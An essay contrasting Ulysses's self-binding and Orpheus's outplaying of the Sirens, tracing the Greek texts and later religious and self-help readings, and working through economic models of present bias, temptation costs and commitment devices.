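# Orpheus and Ulysses: Outplaying Temptation or Binding Oneself Against It

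## The two escapes from the Sirens in the Greek texts

The Sirens of Greek myth are singers on an island whose song draws sailors ashore to their deaths. In two famous stories, a ship passes the island and survives. In one, the crew tie their captain, Ulysses (the Latin name of Odysseus), to the mast. In the other, the musician Orpheus plays his lyre over the song aboard the Argo. Economists and philosophers use the first story as their standard example of how people can guard against a change of mind they foresee. Preachers, a pope and self-help writers have contrasted it with the second, which they present as another way to handle temptation.

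Ulysses stands for binding oneself against temptation, and Orpheus for outplaying it. Binding means removing or penalising a future option so that one cannot or will not take it when tempted. Outplaying means leaving the tempting option open and making the better course more attractive at the moment of choice. The ancient poems fit this contrast only partly. Ulysses uses one method on himself and another on his crew, and in the best-known Greek account Orpheus overcomes the Sirens at least as much by the noise of his music as by its beauty.

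### Ulysses at the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey* (translated by A. T. Murray, 1919), Ulysses tells the story himself. Before he leaves Circe's island, the goddess warns him about the Sirens, who sit in a meadow beside a great heap of rotting bones. She says that any man who comes near them in ignorance and hears their voices never sees his wife and children again. She tells him to row past and stop his comrades' ears with softened wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot, upright at the mast, and fasten the rope ends to it. If he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope.

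The ropes are therefore optional, since Ulysses could have plugged his own ears with wax as well as his crew's. He needs the mast only because he wants to hear the song. When he tells his men the plan, he says that Circe "bade" him alone to listen, though she had only permitted it.

Near the island the wind drops, so the men furl the sail and row. Ulysses cuts up a cake of wax with his sword, kneads it soft in the sun and plugs the men's ears with it. The men then tie him up. The Sirens begin to sing when the ship is within shouting distance. They greet him by name and say that they know all that Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and all that happens on earth, and that every visitor goes away wiser. He wants to stay and listen, and signals with his eyebrows to be released. The crew row on, and Perimedes and Eurylochus get up to add ropes and tighten them. Once the song is out of earshot,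 the men take out the wax and untie him.

Circe's advice lets Ulysses hear the Sirens, as he wanted. Dickinson College Commentaries describes it as "a way of experiencing their power without penalty". The advice spares him death, but he still has to stand at the mast wanting something he cannot have.

### Orpheus and the noise of the lyre

In myth, the Argo sailed a generation before the Trojan War, but the main Greek poem about the voyage, *The Argonautica* of Apollonius Rhodius, dates from the third century BC, long after Homer. R. C. Seaton translated it in 1912. Homer may still have taken the Sirens from older tales of the Argo. Llanos (2021), in *El episodio de las Sirenas en Argonáuticas de Apolonio de Rodas*, reports that scholars suspect this because Homer places the Sirens between Circe and the Wandering Rocks, an episode with strong links to the Argo. There is no direct evidence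 for the borrowing.

Apollonius tells the episode in about thirty lines, which Sacred Texts prints in Greek with Seaton's English translation. A fresh west wind is driving the ship when the heroes sight the island. The Sirens, part bird and part girl, keep watch over its harbour and start to sing, and the crew are about to throw their mooring ropes ashore. Orpheus strings his lyre and plays a quick tune. The lyre overpowers the girls' voices, and wind and wave carry the ship onward while the Sirens keep singing. One man, Butes, still leaps from his bench and swims for the beach. He would have died there, but Aphrodite takes pity on him, pulls him from the water and settles him at Lilybaeum in Sicily. The others sail on in anguish, and Apollonius does not explain whether they grieve for Butes or for the song.

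In these lines, Apollonius does not present Orpheus's tune as lovelier than the Sirens' song. Seaton translates it as a "hasty snatch of a rippling melody", and Apollonius says its purpose is to fill the men's ears with the sound of plucked strings. The Greek noun for that sound, *kregmos*, means a twang. Llanos points out that Apollonius uses the verb for the ringing in their ears only twice elsewhere, once for the sea and once for sea-birds. The verb for the lyre's victory comes from the word for force.

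In the crew list of the *Argonautica* (1.23-34), Apollonius of Rhodes twice uses the verb *thelgein*, "to enchant", for what Orpheus's music does to rocks, rivers and oak trees. In the Siren episode he uses the verb for the Sirens but never for Orpheus. A reader who remembers the oak trees may assume that Orpheus's music enchants here too, but the lines describe one sound masking another.

Llanos comes close to the same conclusion, remarking that the whole conflict seems to depend on volume. The interpretation depends largely on one adjective, *akriton*, which Apollonius applies to the Sirens' voice as the ship draws away. Seaton translates it as "ceaseless", while the Spanish version that Llanos quotes has "indistinct". If "indistinct" is right, the Sirens are still singing at full strength but the crew can no longer make them out. Some scholars deny that the scene is a musical contest.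 Llanos replies that readers who knew Homer and the singing matches of other Greek poems would have expected one. That is a fair point about readers, but a performer can still win a musical contest by being louder.

Accounts differ on when Butes jumps. Apollonius narrates his leap after Orpheus has begun to play, and "even so" in Seaton's translation implies that he jumps in spite of the music. Llanos's plot summary puts the leap before Orpheus could act. The order matters because Orpheus's method failed on one listener if Butes heard the Sirens through the lyre, whereas Orpheus simply started too late if Butes had already jumped. The Greek favours the first reading, since "even so" comes directly after the lyre overpowers the Sirens' song and the ship escapes.

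The weather also differs between the poems. Ulysses's crew lose their wind and have to row out of danger, so it matters greatly that they cannot hear. The Argo has a following wind, so Orpheus needs to hold the men's attention only until the ship clears the harbour.

### Where the music becomes better

Later writers changed what Orpheus does. *The Library*, Apollodorus's handbook of myth, which J. G. Frazer edited in 1921, covers the scene in two sentences. Orpheus "restrained the Argonauts by chanting a counter-melody", and only Butes swam off, and Aphrodite rescued him. Here Orpheus sings, and his song works on the men, but Apollodorus does not say whether it was better than the Sirens'. Frazer notes that Apollodorus's account of the voyage rests mainly on Apollonius, so it is hardly independent evidence.

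A chorus in *Medea*, a tragedy by the first-century AD Roman playwright Seneca, supports the idea that Orpheus won by playing better music. In the translation at Theoi, he answers on his lyre and "well-nigh forced the Siren to follow", although she was used to holding ships spellbound herself. Loudness alone would not explain this effect. The same chorus also shows the limits of relying on a musician, since Orpheus was so stunned when the Argo met the Clashing Rocks earlier in the voyage that he stopped playing.

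The fullest version is *The Orphic Argonautica*, which Jason Colavito translated in 2011. Karanika (2010), in *Inside Orpheus' Songs*, dates the Greek poem to around the fifth century AD, some seven hundred years after Apollonius. Orpheus narrates. Enraptured by the Sirens' song, the heroes let go of their oars, and the helmsman, Ancaeus, steers straight for the headland. Orpheus then sings of a quarrel between Zeus and Poseidon, in which Poseidon broke up Lycaonia with his trident and scattered it over the sea as the islands of Euboea, Sardinia and Cyprus. The Sirens fall silent. One drops a flute and another a lyre, and they throw themselves into the sea and turn to rock.

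This version is the clearest ancient case of Orpheus as the superior artist, though Orpheus himself is telling the story. It is an odd case of outplaying, because he never says the crew came to prefer his song, only that the Sirens stopped, which left nothing to resist. Butes is on the crew list here too, but he stays in the ship.

### Cheiron's advice

The Argonauts of Apollonius of Rhodes sail up to the Sirens' island without any warning, and Orpheus seems to improvise. But in the crew list, Apollonius says that Jason brought Orpheus aboard on the orders of the wise centaur Cheiron, and gives no reason for the orders.

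An ancient commentator explained why Orpheus, who lacked strength, sailed with heroes. According to the note, which Living Poets' *Scholion, Apollonius of Rhodes Argonautica 1.23* gives in Greek and English, the prophet Cheiron had foretold that they could get past even the Sirens with Orpheus aboard. Some manuscripts credit this explanation to Herodorus, who wrote about myth around 400 BC. If that is correct, the link between Orpheus and the Sirens is older than Apollonius's poem.

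The note should be read with some caution, because Karanika sees it as part of an ancient debate about why a musician joined a heroic expedition, and commentators sometimes invent solutions to such puzzles. Still, it agrees with what Apollonius says about Cheiron's orders. On this account, both escapes depended on foresight. Circe explained the danger to Ulysses, who explained it to his crew. Cheiron made sure Orpheus was on board, but Apollonius never shows anyone telling the crew why he was needed.

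### The two plans side by side

The table follows Homer for Ulysses and Apollonius, with the commentator's note, for the Argonauts.

| | Ulysses | The Argonauts |
|---|---|---|
| What they prepare | Wax, ropes and an order to tighten the ropes if he begs | A musician in the crew |
| What changes at the moment of temptation | The options, for Ulysses: he cannot leave the mast, and the song pulls at full strength. The pull, for his crew: they hear nothing | The pull: the lyre covers the song, and the men remain free to land or jump |
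| Who acts for whom | Ulysses protects the crew, and the crew hold Ulysses | Orpheus acts for everyone |
| Who still hears the song | Ulysses, until the ship is out of range | Everyone at first; after that Butes, and the rest indistinctly or not at all |
| How the plan can fail | No warning comes, a rope gives way, or the crew obey his plea | The musician is missing, late or struck dumb, or one man hears the Sirens anyway |

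Ulysses's oarsmen and the Argonauts have more in common than the usual contrast allows. Both crews could steer for the island, and both escape because the song does not properly reach them, whether because Ulysses has stopped their ears with wax or because Orpheus is drowning it out with his own music. The real opposite of Apollonius's Orpheus is Ulysses himself, who hears the whole song but cannot act on it because he is tied to the mast.

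The plans also have different drawbacks. Ulysses heard the song, as he wanted, but struggled against the ropes while he listened. The Argonauts missed most of the song after the first notes, and they lost a shipmate. In modern retellings where Orpheus's music is more beautiful than the Sirens', missing the song is no loss, because the crew hear something better.

### Naming the problem

Economists call Ulysses's trouble dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring one option in advance and another when the moment comes, with no new information. On Circe's island, Ulysses prefers sailing past the Sirens to landing, but he wants to land once he hears them. A captain who turns towards an island on learning that it has fresh water is not being inconsistent, because he has new information. Ulysses does hear a new offer, of wisdom and a safe departure, but Circe had already told him what happened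 to the men who believed it.

The Argonauts are a less clear example of the same reversal. They want to get home, and for a moment they want to land instead, but they have made no plan about the Sirens because nobody has told them the Sirens are there.

Precommitment means acting now to constrain what one will do later, when one expects to want something else. A commitment device is the arrangement that imposes the constraint, such as a locked savings account or a deposit that a person forfeits by breaking a promise. Ulysses's device has two parts, the ropes and an advance order that the crew tie him tighter if he pleads for release. The order matters because he is the captain and could normally cancel his earlier commands.

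Taking Orpheus along is preparation without precommitment. It closes off nothing, as Butes demonstrates.

A person is sophisticated if they foresee their own change of preference, and naive if they don't. Ulysses is sophisticated because Circe warned him. A naive traveller would know about the Sirens but feel sure that he would keep rowing, and so bring neither wax nor rope. The Argonauts are naive only in a loose sense, since they had no chance to predict how they would react, and Cheiron had already done so for them.

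Sophistication means predicting one's own lapses, but predicting a lapse does not prevent it. Circe also warned Ulysses about Scylla, the six-headed monster in the strait beyond the Sirens, and told him to row past without stopping to arm himself. In Homer, he puts on his armour anyway, takes up two spears and stands on the foredeck. He says he forgot what she told him. He had wanted to fight Scylla from the start, so this is not a clean reversal of preference. But Circe had warned him as plainly about Scylla as about the Sirens, and this time he had not ordered anyone to stop him.

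## How modern writers use the contrast

Economists took up the story of Ulysses but not that of Orpheus. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), by the American economist Robert Strotz, has as its epigraph Ulysses's instructions to his crew, including the order to tighten his bonds if he begs for release. Strotz was studying dynamic inconsistency in people's spending plans. He thought that people who foresee the problem can either precommit or choose the best of the plans they will actually keep, which he called consistent planning. His examples of precommitment include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments, although he could have earned interest on the money. He also called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people", with marriage as a possible exception.

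The psychiatrist George Ainslie brought the problem into psychology. In *Specious Reward* (1975), he called Strotz the only modern author who had analysed it in detail. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), counts an act as commitment only if it closes off later options and is easier than resisting the temptation would be, which rules out taking Orpheus aboard.

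### Ainslie's four tactics

In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie (1992) distinguished four tactics people use to guard against their own impulses: external devices, control of attention, preparation of emotion, and personal rules.

External devices work through a person's physical or social surroundings. A dieter keeps fattening food out of the house, or leaves money with a friend who will give it away if the dieter overeats. Ainslie cites the economist Alfred Marshall on drinkers who could not resist alcohol at home, so they paid a shopkeeper high prices to store it and sell it to them a little at a time. The tactic does not require much intelligence, since some of the pigeons in one of Ainslie's experiments learned to make a response that removed a small, immediate food reward and left only a larger, later one. Ainslie's literary example of an external device is Ulysses's ropes.

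People who control their attention keep their minds off the temptation, but they may also miss things they need to know. Preparation of emotion means stopping a feeling before it builds, or cultivating another feeling that works against it. Some therapists advise smokers to imagine that cigarette smoke is car exhaust. A person who expects to feel unwelcome tenderness may summon rage.

People who follow personal rules treat today's choice as a sign of what they will do every other time, so one lapse makes them lose confidence in the whole plan. In *“Eyes open” self-control*, Ainslie describes how such self-prediction lets people form "self-enforcing intertemporal contracts". Nobody on Ulysses' or Orpheus' ship uses such a rule. A sailor who did would row past the Sirens with his ears open, because if he landed there he would expect to land at every similar island.

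The wax is harder to place, since it works by controlling attention. Ainslie puts it with the external devices, because it is as stable as they are and, like them, has to be at hand. (He also says that Ulysses stopped his own ears with it, which is a slip. In Homer the wax is for the crew.)

Strotz does not mention Orpheus when he sets out his two strategies, and neither does Ainslie in describing the first three tactics, but Orpheus still fits Ainslie's scheme. The Orpheus of Apollonius, who covers one sound with another, does the same job as the wax. The later Orpheus, whose music is lovelier than the Sirens', gives the men an appetite for the alternative, which Ainslie treats as a way of preparing emotion. But when something outside the person produces the change of feeling, Ainslie counts it as an external device, as with naloxone, a drug that spoils the appetite for opiates. A musician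 on deck is as external as a rope, so on this classification both heroes used external devices, though Ulysses's restricts what he can do and Orpheus's alters what the men want or hear. Someone who has learned to love the better song and can sing it unaided comes closer to preparing their own emotions.

Ainslie tells one myth that resembles the story of Orpheus. Atalanta, the fastest runner alive, could marry only a man who beat her in a race, and her suitor Hippomenes won by throwing golden apples near her as she ran. It is unclear from the myth whether she wanted to marry. If she did, the apples helped her by briefly tempting her away from winning, which was keeping her from what she wanted most.

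### Preachers and a pope

Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, compared Orpheus and Ulysses in *Wisdom of the Ancients* (1609), where he interprets Greek myths as allegories. In the translation at Project Gutenberg, he describes "two different remedies" against the Sirens, who stand for harmful pleasures. Orpheus escaped "without any binding at all", by loudly singing the praises of the gods to his harp and drowning out the Sirens' voices. Bacon keeps the loudness of Apollonius's version and gives the song a religious subject. Modern preachers have preferred the milder Orpheus of another chapter, *Orpheus; or Philosophy*, who draws everything after him "by sweet and gentle measures".

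Tran (2016), in the short devotional article *The Sweetest Song I*, asks which captain had the better strategy. Tran grants that both knew their limits, but argues that people who rely on restrictions still feel "inner-torment" while they resist, whereas listening to Christ, whom Tran calls the only Orpheus, brings peace as well as safety. *Trusting in the Superior Satisfaction in Christ Alone* (Servants of Grace) is more critical of restraint, likening the wax and ropes to the asceticism that Paul warned the Colossians against. It says Jason did better because he filled his men's ears with "a superior beauty". *Ancient Greek Myth on the Power of Christ’s Beauty* (Christianity Today) offers preachers a version in which Ulysses goes "mad with desire" and Jason's crew sail past "unscathed". None of the three mentions Butes, the member of Jason's crew who jumped overboard.

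These writers claim that binding stops the act but leaves the desire intact, and that a greater pleasure can displace the desire itself. Ainslie reports that contracts with fines helped people to stop smoking, but only while the contracts were in force, which fits the first claim.

Thomas Chalmers, an early nineteenth-century Scottish minister, made the second claim without the myth in "The Expulsive Power of a New Affection", a sermon on the biblical command not to love the world. He says a preacher can try to convince people that the world is not worth loving, or can offer them God as something better to love. Chalmers thinks the first method fails because the heart cannot bear to be empty and gives up an old affection only for a new one. His target is therefore the moralist who relies on argument, which makes the sermon a weaker case against Ulysses than it may seem. Ulysses assumed he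 would want the song and asked to be tied up, rather than trying to talk himself out of wanting it.

Chalmers's psychology is also found outside Christianity. Ainslie quotes Bacon's praise for writers who "set affection against affection" and the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion.

Pope Francis applied the myth to a different temptation, cultural consumerism. In *Incontro con gli studenti e il mondo accademico*, a speech to students in Bologna on 1 October 2017, he said that study should help people look for meaning in life, and that many sirens now distract them from the search. He recalled that Ulysses used ropes and wax, while Orpheus enchanted the Sirens with a more beautiful melody. He urged the students to answer the "refrains" of cultural consumerism with firm choices, research, knowledge and sharing. Francis repeated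 the passage in paragraph 223 of *Christus Vivit* (2019), his exhortation to young people.

In Apollonius nobody enchants the Sirens. Francis's version is closer to Seneca's chorus and the late *Orphic Argonautica*. It also gives Orpheus the more ambitious task of winning over the tempters instead of shielding the people they tempt. Francis does not explain how research and sharing would win over the people who sell consumer culture, but his advice to the students would be just as sound if the selling continued.

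*Spiritual Discernment in 'Christus Vivit'*, published in La Civiltà Cattolica, comments that both images are positive but that the pope prefers Orpheus. Another passage in *Christus Vivit* supports that reading. Two paragraphs before he mentions the Sirens, Francis criticises Catholic schools that resemble a "bunker", protecting pupils from errors outside and leaving them unprepared for the world they meet when they graduate. The same criticism would apply to the wax Ulysses used to block his crew's ears.

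### Self-help writers

Brian Johnson, who writes short lessons for the self-improvement company Heroic, ranks the two heroes the other way. In Heroic's *Jason and the Argonauts (+ Pema Chödrön)*, he describes Ulysses's method as playing "offense" with willpower, which means working out where temptation will arise and committing oneself beforehand. Orpheus is the "defense", for people whose plans have failed or who, like the Argonauts in Johnson's account, never made any. Johnson's Orpheus plays louder and louder, much as he does in Apollonius. Johnson uses the story to illustrate the Buddhist teacher Pema Chödrön's advice to do something different, such as singing or running around the block, when one notices a bad habit starting. The advice does not require the new activity to be more attractive than the old one.

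Johnson's ranking depends on the Argonauts having no plan, and it loses its basis if Cheiron sent Orpheus along because of the Sirens.

The blogger visakanv (2011), in *dealing with siren songs*, knows about Cheiron's warning and ranks neither hero above the other. visakanv suggests that to quit smoking, Jason might take up marathon running, while Odysseus would avoid his smoker friends and never carry enough money for a pack. The blogger uses both methods against internet distractions, writing in a room with no connection and planning articles until the excitement makes the distractions unimportant.

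### Does Ulysses's suffering count against him?

The preachers are right that Ulysses suffers, and anyone who recommends binding should count that as a cost.

Some external devices, though, weaken or remove the temptation itself. Ulysses's crew, with wax in their ears, feel no pull. Someone who keeps alcohol in a locked cupboard may think about it all evening, while someone who lives far from the nearest shop may think about it less.

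A larger gap in the argument is that even if a stronger attraction would be more pleasant than ropes, one may not be available when a person needs it. Jason had the best musician in Greek myth on board, and even so his men were about to throw their mooring ropes ashore when Orpheus began to play. Most people who are trying to stop drinking have no comparable help. A Christian can reply that Christ is always present, and for a believer this may settle whether something better exists. But the believer may not feel the attraction on a bad evening, and on Chalmers's own account only an affection that a person feels can drive out another.

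A stronger attraction may also be a worse one. Chalmers describes a youth who stops idolising pleasure because he has begun to idolise wealth. Ainslie warns that feelings people cultivate to defeat an impulse can grow until they become a nuisance themselves, giving obsessional thoughts as an example.

The two methods can be combined. Jason could have brought rope as well as Orpheus, and might then have kept Butes in the boat. A drinker can clear the house of alcohol and also join a choir, relying on the lack of alcohol at home until the singing becomes a pleasure. Ainslie describes external devices as a platform on which people can build other tactics, although he says that they can also get in the way. This may happen when a device blocks the alternative along with the temptation. A man tied to a mast can still hear a lyre, but wax in his ears would shut out Orpheus as well as the Sirens.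 Similarly, someone who avoids all parties to avoid drinking may never meet the friends who would have made sobriety worth having.

### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), adapted from his lecture of 12 November 2025, Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The man who told them to row on and the man who now wants to stop are both their captain, and the second gave the more recent order. In its announcement of the lecture, *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, the University of Oxford asked more generally when self-imposed constraints make people freer and when they become a form of domination. Pelc also applies this question to governments, since leaders may print money before an election or impose tariffs to please a lobby.

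Strotz had met the same problem with a person who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. "At which date should sovereignty inhere in the maker?" he asked. He doubted that the question had a neutral answer, because he thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" with conflicting interests. In practice, he suggested trusting people's judgement when they compare periods that are all still some way off. For example, a Mr Smith in the mid-1950s can fairly compare his needs in 1960 with his needs in 1970, because he is not yet tempted to favour either year.

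Strotz's rule favours the judgment Ulysses made on Circe's island, where he weighed the Sirens against his homecoming while both were still out of reach. The crew have another reason to follow that judgment. He told them in advance that he would beg, so when he does, they learn nothing he had not expected. But because they cannot hear him and have orders to ignore him, they would have tightened the ropes even if he had spotted a reef and signalled them to turn.

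Orpheus restrains nobody and leaves no one with conflicting orders to obey, but he still decides for his shipmates which of their wishes has authority. When he starts to play, they want to land, and none of them has asked for music. He acts on their wish to get home and against their wish to go ashore.

The philosopher David Enoch (2021), in *Autonomy as Non-Alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, holds that autonomy can mean living in harmony with one's deep commitments or having the final word. Both escapes serve the deeper wish to get home. Ulysses chooses to give up the final word while the song lasts. The Argonauts keep it, yet they never agreed to what Orpheus does to them. Their lack of agreement may matter less than it seems, since Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutions, disputes the assumption that people must impose a commitment on themselves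 for it to be real.

How much choice Orpheus leaves his shipmates also depends on how he wins. If he drowns out the Sirens, he keeps the men from hearing one of the two songs. If he plays something more beautiful, they can hear both and follow the one they prefer, although the Sirens could defend their own singing in the same way. People who pick their own music in advance, as visakanv does, have at least agreed to it. But an earlier self is still arranging what a later self will want, so Pelc's question applies to them as much as to Ulysses.

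## What models of changing preference say about each strategy

Economists most often explain changes of mind like Ulysses's by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available immediately. Strotz showed that people keep to their plans if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each extra year of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. People who also give extra weight to the present will plan to be patient and then change their minds when the moment comes.

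Suppose Ulysses values delayed rewards at half their worth. If he stays on course, he gets a homecoming worth 10 later, and if he lands on the Sirens' island, he gets a pleasure worth 6 at once. On Circe's island both rewards are still to come, so he halves both and prefers the homecoming, 5 to 3. Within earshot of the Sirens he halves only the homecoming, so he prefers to land, 6 to 5.

He would stay aboard if landing brought an immediate fine of more than 1, or if staying let him immediately enjoy music worth more than 1. Neither removes the bias, because he still counts his homecoming at half its value and would land if the fine lapsed or the music stopped.

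### A rope, a song and a fine

The methods lead to different results when Ulysses can't tell in advance how strong the temptation will be. Suppose landing is worth 6 on 80% of voyages, 8 on 10% and 14 on the remaining 10%, perhaps because there are castaways to rescue. The table gives each outcome as Ulysses values it before he sails.

| Value of landing | Chance | No precaution | Complete binding | Music worth 2 | Fine of 2 |
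|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | Lands: 6 | Stays: 10 | Stays: 12 | Stays: 10 |
| 8 | 10% | Lands: 8 | Stays: 10 | Lands: 8 | Lands: 6 |
| 14 | 10% | Lands: 14 | Stays: 10 | Lands: 14 | Lands: 12 |
| Average | | 7 | 10 | 11.8 | 9.8 |

The music and the fine lead to the same choices, but the music is worth 2 more on average. Of that, 1.6 comes from the pleasure of listening, which is worth 2 on four voyages in five. The other 0.4 is the average amount he pays in fines for landing.

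Without the pleasure and the fines, those choices average 10.2, barely more than the 10 he gets from the rope. If the music costs more than 1.8 a voyage to supply, Ulysses does better with the rope, assuming the rope is free and painless.

The rope and the music also fail on different voyages. When landing is worth 8, the earlier Ulysses would want to sail on. The rope keeps him aboard, but the music is too weak to do so, as it was for Butes. When landing is worth 14, the earlier Ulysses would have chosen to land too. He can land if he relies on the music, but the rope still keeps him aboard.

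Music or a fine worth anything between 3 and 9 would lead to the right choice in all three cases. But Ulysses would have to know the possible temptations well enough to choose the strength. A fine above 4 would also leave him worse off on average than the rope, because he would pay it every time he was right to land.

### When resisting is itself unpleasant

In this example a temptation does no harm if Ulysses resists it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) dropped that assumption in *Temptation and Self-Control*. They describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger by lunchtime. If both are on the menu, the person may order the vegetarian dish and still be worse off than in a restaurant that serves no hamburgers. The difference is the discomfort of resisting an available temptation, called the self-control cost.

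Their formula for the value of a menu A, meaning the set of options open at the moment of choice, is

W(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Here u is how good an option is when it is the only one, and v is how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The self-control cost is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one the person chooses.

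Let staying on course have u = 10 and v = 0, and let yielding have u = 0 and v = 6. With both options open, u + v is 10 for staying and 6 for yielding, so Ulysses stays. But resisting temptation has a self-control cost of 6, so the open menu is worth only 4. If he binds himself, staying is the only option, so there is no self-control cost and the menu is worth 10.

A person with present bias alone would pay for a rope only if they expected to give in. Here Ulysses gains 6 from the rope even though he would have resisted without it. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) found people who fit this pattern in a laboratory test, and drew the lesson that a smoking ban could help former smokers who would not have relapsed, because it spares them the effort of resisting.

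Outplaying can remove the same loss. If music makes staying as tempting as yielding, raising its v from 0 to 6, the open menu is worth 16 − 6 = 10, the same as the bound one. Drowning out the Sirens, as Orpheus does in Apollonius, instead lowers the v of yielding, and if it removes the temptation entirely, the menu is again worth 10. Making staying even more tempting adds nothing. Music beats the rope in this model only if it also raises u, which means it must be worth hearing even when there is nothing to resist.

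A fine may do much less. If it lowers the u of yielding but not the craving, the open menu is still worth 4, because Ulysses was going to resist anyway and resisting is just as hard.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, halving the gap in temptation halves the effort of resisting. In Noor and Takeoka's *Uphill self-control* (2010), each further bit of resistance can take more effort than the last. Suppose the effort equals the gap squared, divided by six. A gap of 6 still takes 6 units of effort, but a gap of 3 takes only 1.5, so mediocre music that closes half the gap reduces the effort by three-quarters. Then a drinker might benefit a good deal from an evening class that is only half as tempting as the pub.

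The formula fits Ulysses's crew better than Ulysses. The crew hear nothing, so a temptation cost of zero is reasonable for them. Ulysses at the mast also has only one option, so the formula gives him a cost of zero too, yet in Homer he hears the song and signals to be released. One could subtract his suffering from the u of staying, but the formula would not explain why he suffers. The devotional writers who object to the rope are concerned with this suffering.

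Gul and Pesendorfer also differ from Strotz on whose preferences count. Their newer model assumes a single Ulysses whose preferences stay the same across the two periods but who finds some choices hard, so removing an unwanted temptation clearly makes him better off. In Strotz's model, removing an option pleases the earlier self at the expense of the later one, so it is not clearly an improvement.

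### Longer plans

Unlike Ulysses, who faces one temptation at a time, a student writing a thesis may face one every day. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, represent such a task as a graph, where points are stages of the task and arrows between them are possible next steps, each with a cost or a reward. The planner moves from start to finish, and at every point weighs the costs and rewards of the next step b times as heavily as later ones. The halving in the earlier example corresponds to b = 2.

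A sophisticated planner, who foresees the bias at every later point, never incurs more than b times the lowest possible cost. A naive planner's loss can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. When the task is to collect rewards instead, naive planners always get at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while sophisticated ones may get almost nothing.

For example, suppose b = 4, and a prize worth 1 today grows by five-sevenths each day until it is worth about 219 on the tenth day. The planner can take it on any day, but only once. On the ninth day the prize is worth seven-twelfths of its final value, but the planner gives an immediate prize four times the weight, so taking it is more attractive than waiting. A sophisticated planner foresees this on the eighth day and would take the prize then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so they take the prize today, when it is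 worth 1. A naive planner keeps expecting to hold out until the tenth day, but gives in on the eighth and gets about 75.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare several commitment devices the planner could use. One is to pay now to raise later rewards. This resembles outplaying, because every option stays open and the bonus can arrive at the moment of temptation. It fails in this example. To get past the ninth day, the planner needs a bonus that day equal to a third of the final prize. Paying for it at the outset feels four times as expensive, or four-thirds of the final prize. The prize and the bonus together are worth the same amount, so nothing is left over, and taking the 1 at once looks better.

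Kleinberg and colleagues use a graph of this kind to prove that paying for later rewards can still leave a planner with an exponentially small share of the best outcome. Their proof requires a strong bias (b above about 2.6), because the prizes in their construction would not grow under a weaker one. It also concerns rewards that planners buy for themselves, so it does not apply to a shipmate who plays for free.

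Deleting options works much better here. If the planner removes the chance to take the prize on the eighth and ninth days, they wait and collect all 219. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any graph with n points, where n is greater than b, and any number k above 2, removing a well-chosen share 2/k of the arrows ensures that the planner gets at least 1/nᵏ of the best reward. This guarantee is weak for small tasks. With ten points and half the arrows removed, it is only a ten-thousandth of the best reward. It matters more in large tasks, where the unaided planner's share can shrink exponentially.

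A third device adds shortcuts that carry no reward themselves but skip past temptations, and its guarantee is better, at 1/(bn). In the prize example, a shortcut to the tenth day would also secure the whole 219. Adding shortcuts is closer to sailing by another route than to using Ulysses's rope or Orpheus's lyre.

Kleinberg and colleagues also compare deleting options with placing rewards along the route, for planners who must work toward a goal and can give up. Deleting options never requires a larger total reward, and in some graphs it requires only about half as much. But the rewards along the route arrive just after each step, so the bias does not magnify them. It would magnify music that people enjoy at once, so music would do better than these rewards.

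Raising the reward at the end can backfire. Suppose b = 2 and the first stage of a job takes 3 units of effort. The planner can then finish promptly with another 3 units or late with 5.

- With a final reward of 9, the planner would give up if they left the second stage until late, since 5 would feel like 10. They therefore expect to finish promptly. The job seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9, so they start.
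- With a reward of 10, they would finish even if they left it late, so they expect to put it off. The job now seems to cost 6 + 5 = 11, and they never start.
- With a reward of 11, they start and finish late.

Fines can work better than deletion in a related model of naive planners. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) shows that with well-placed fines a planner may need only 1/b of the final reward they would need with deletion. In the example that proves this, the planner follows a long route of small steps and can leave at any point by a demanding shortcut. A small fine makes the shortcut slightly worse than taking one more step, so the planner always intends to take the shortcut next time and never does. If someone deletes the shortcuts instead, the planner sees how much of the route remains and needs a bigger reward to set out. The fine keeps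 the planner going because they wrongly predict what they will do next, so the result may not apply to someone like Ulysses.

Albers and Kraft also show that when the designer knows all the temptations in advance, a planner need never pay such fines, because the threat is enough. But in the earlier example, Ulysses pays on one voyage in five because the fine has to be set before anyone knows what landing will be worth.

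### The case for keeping options open

Strotz wondered why people do not precommit more, and answered that they are unsure what they will want later and what opportunities will come up. People pay to keep their options open for the same reason. Strotz thought precommitment was always the better strategy under certainty but "only occasionally a feasible strategy" in practice. He supposed that most people instead learn from parents and social pressure to plan consistently, apart from the occasional binge.

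Ainslie had a similar reservation, warning in 1975 that such devices "may reduce rather than increase reward in a changing environment" (quoted in Newall and Peacey, 2026, *It will be worth it, in the end*).

This is the voyage on which landing is worth 14, and its importance depends on how often such voyages happen. If landing were always worth either 6 or 14, the rope would still beat taking no precaution as long as 14 was less likely than 6. The objection is stronger when Ulysses could use a milder method, since a modest fine or some music would have let him land on the rare occasions when he should.

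The objection cannot be expressed in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. As Toussaert points out, a person in the model always finds committing to some single option at least as good as keeping the whole menu open, so nobody has a reason to wait and see. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall 2013) extends the model to a person who expects temptation but is also unsure what will be best, and so has reasons both to close off options and to keep them.

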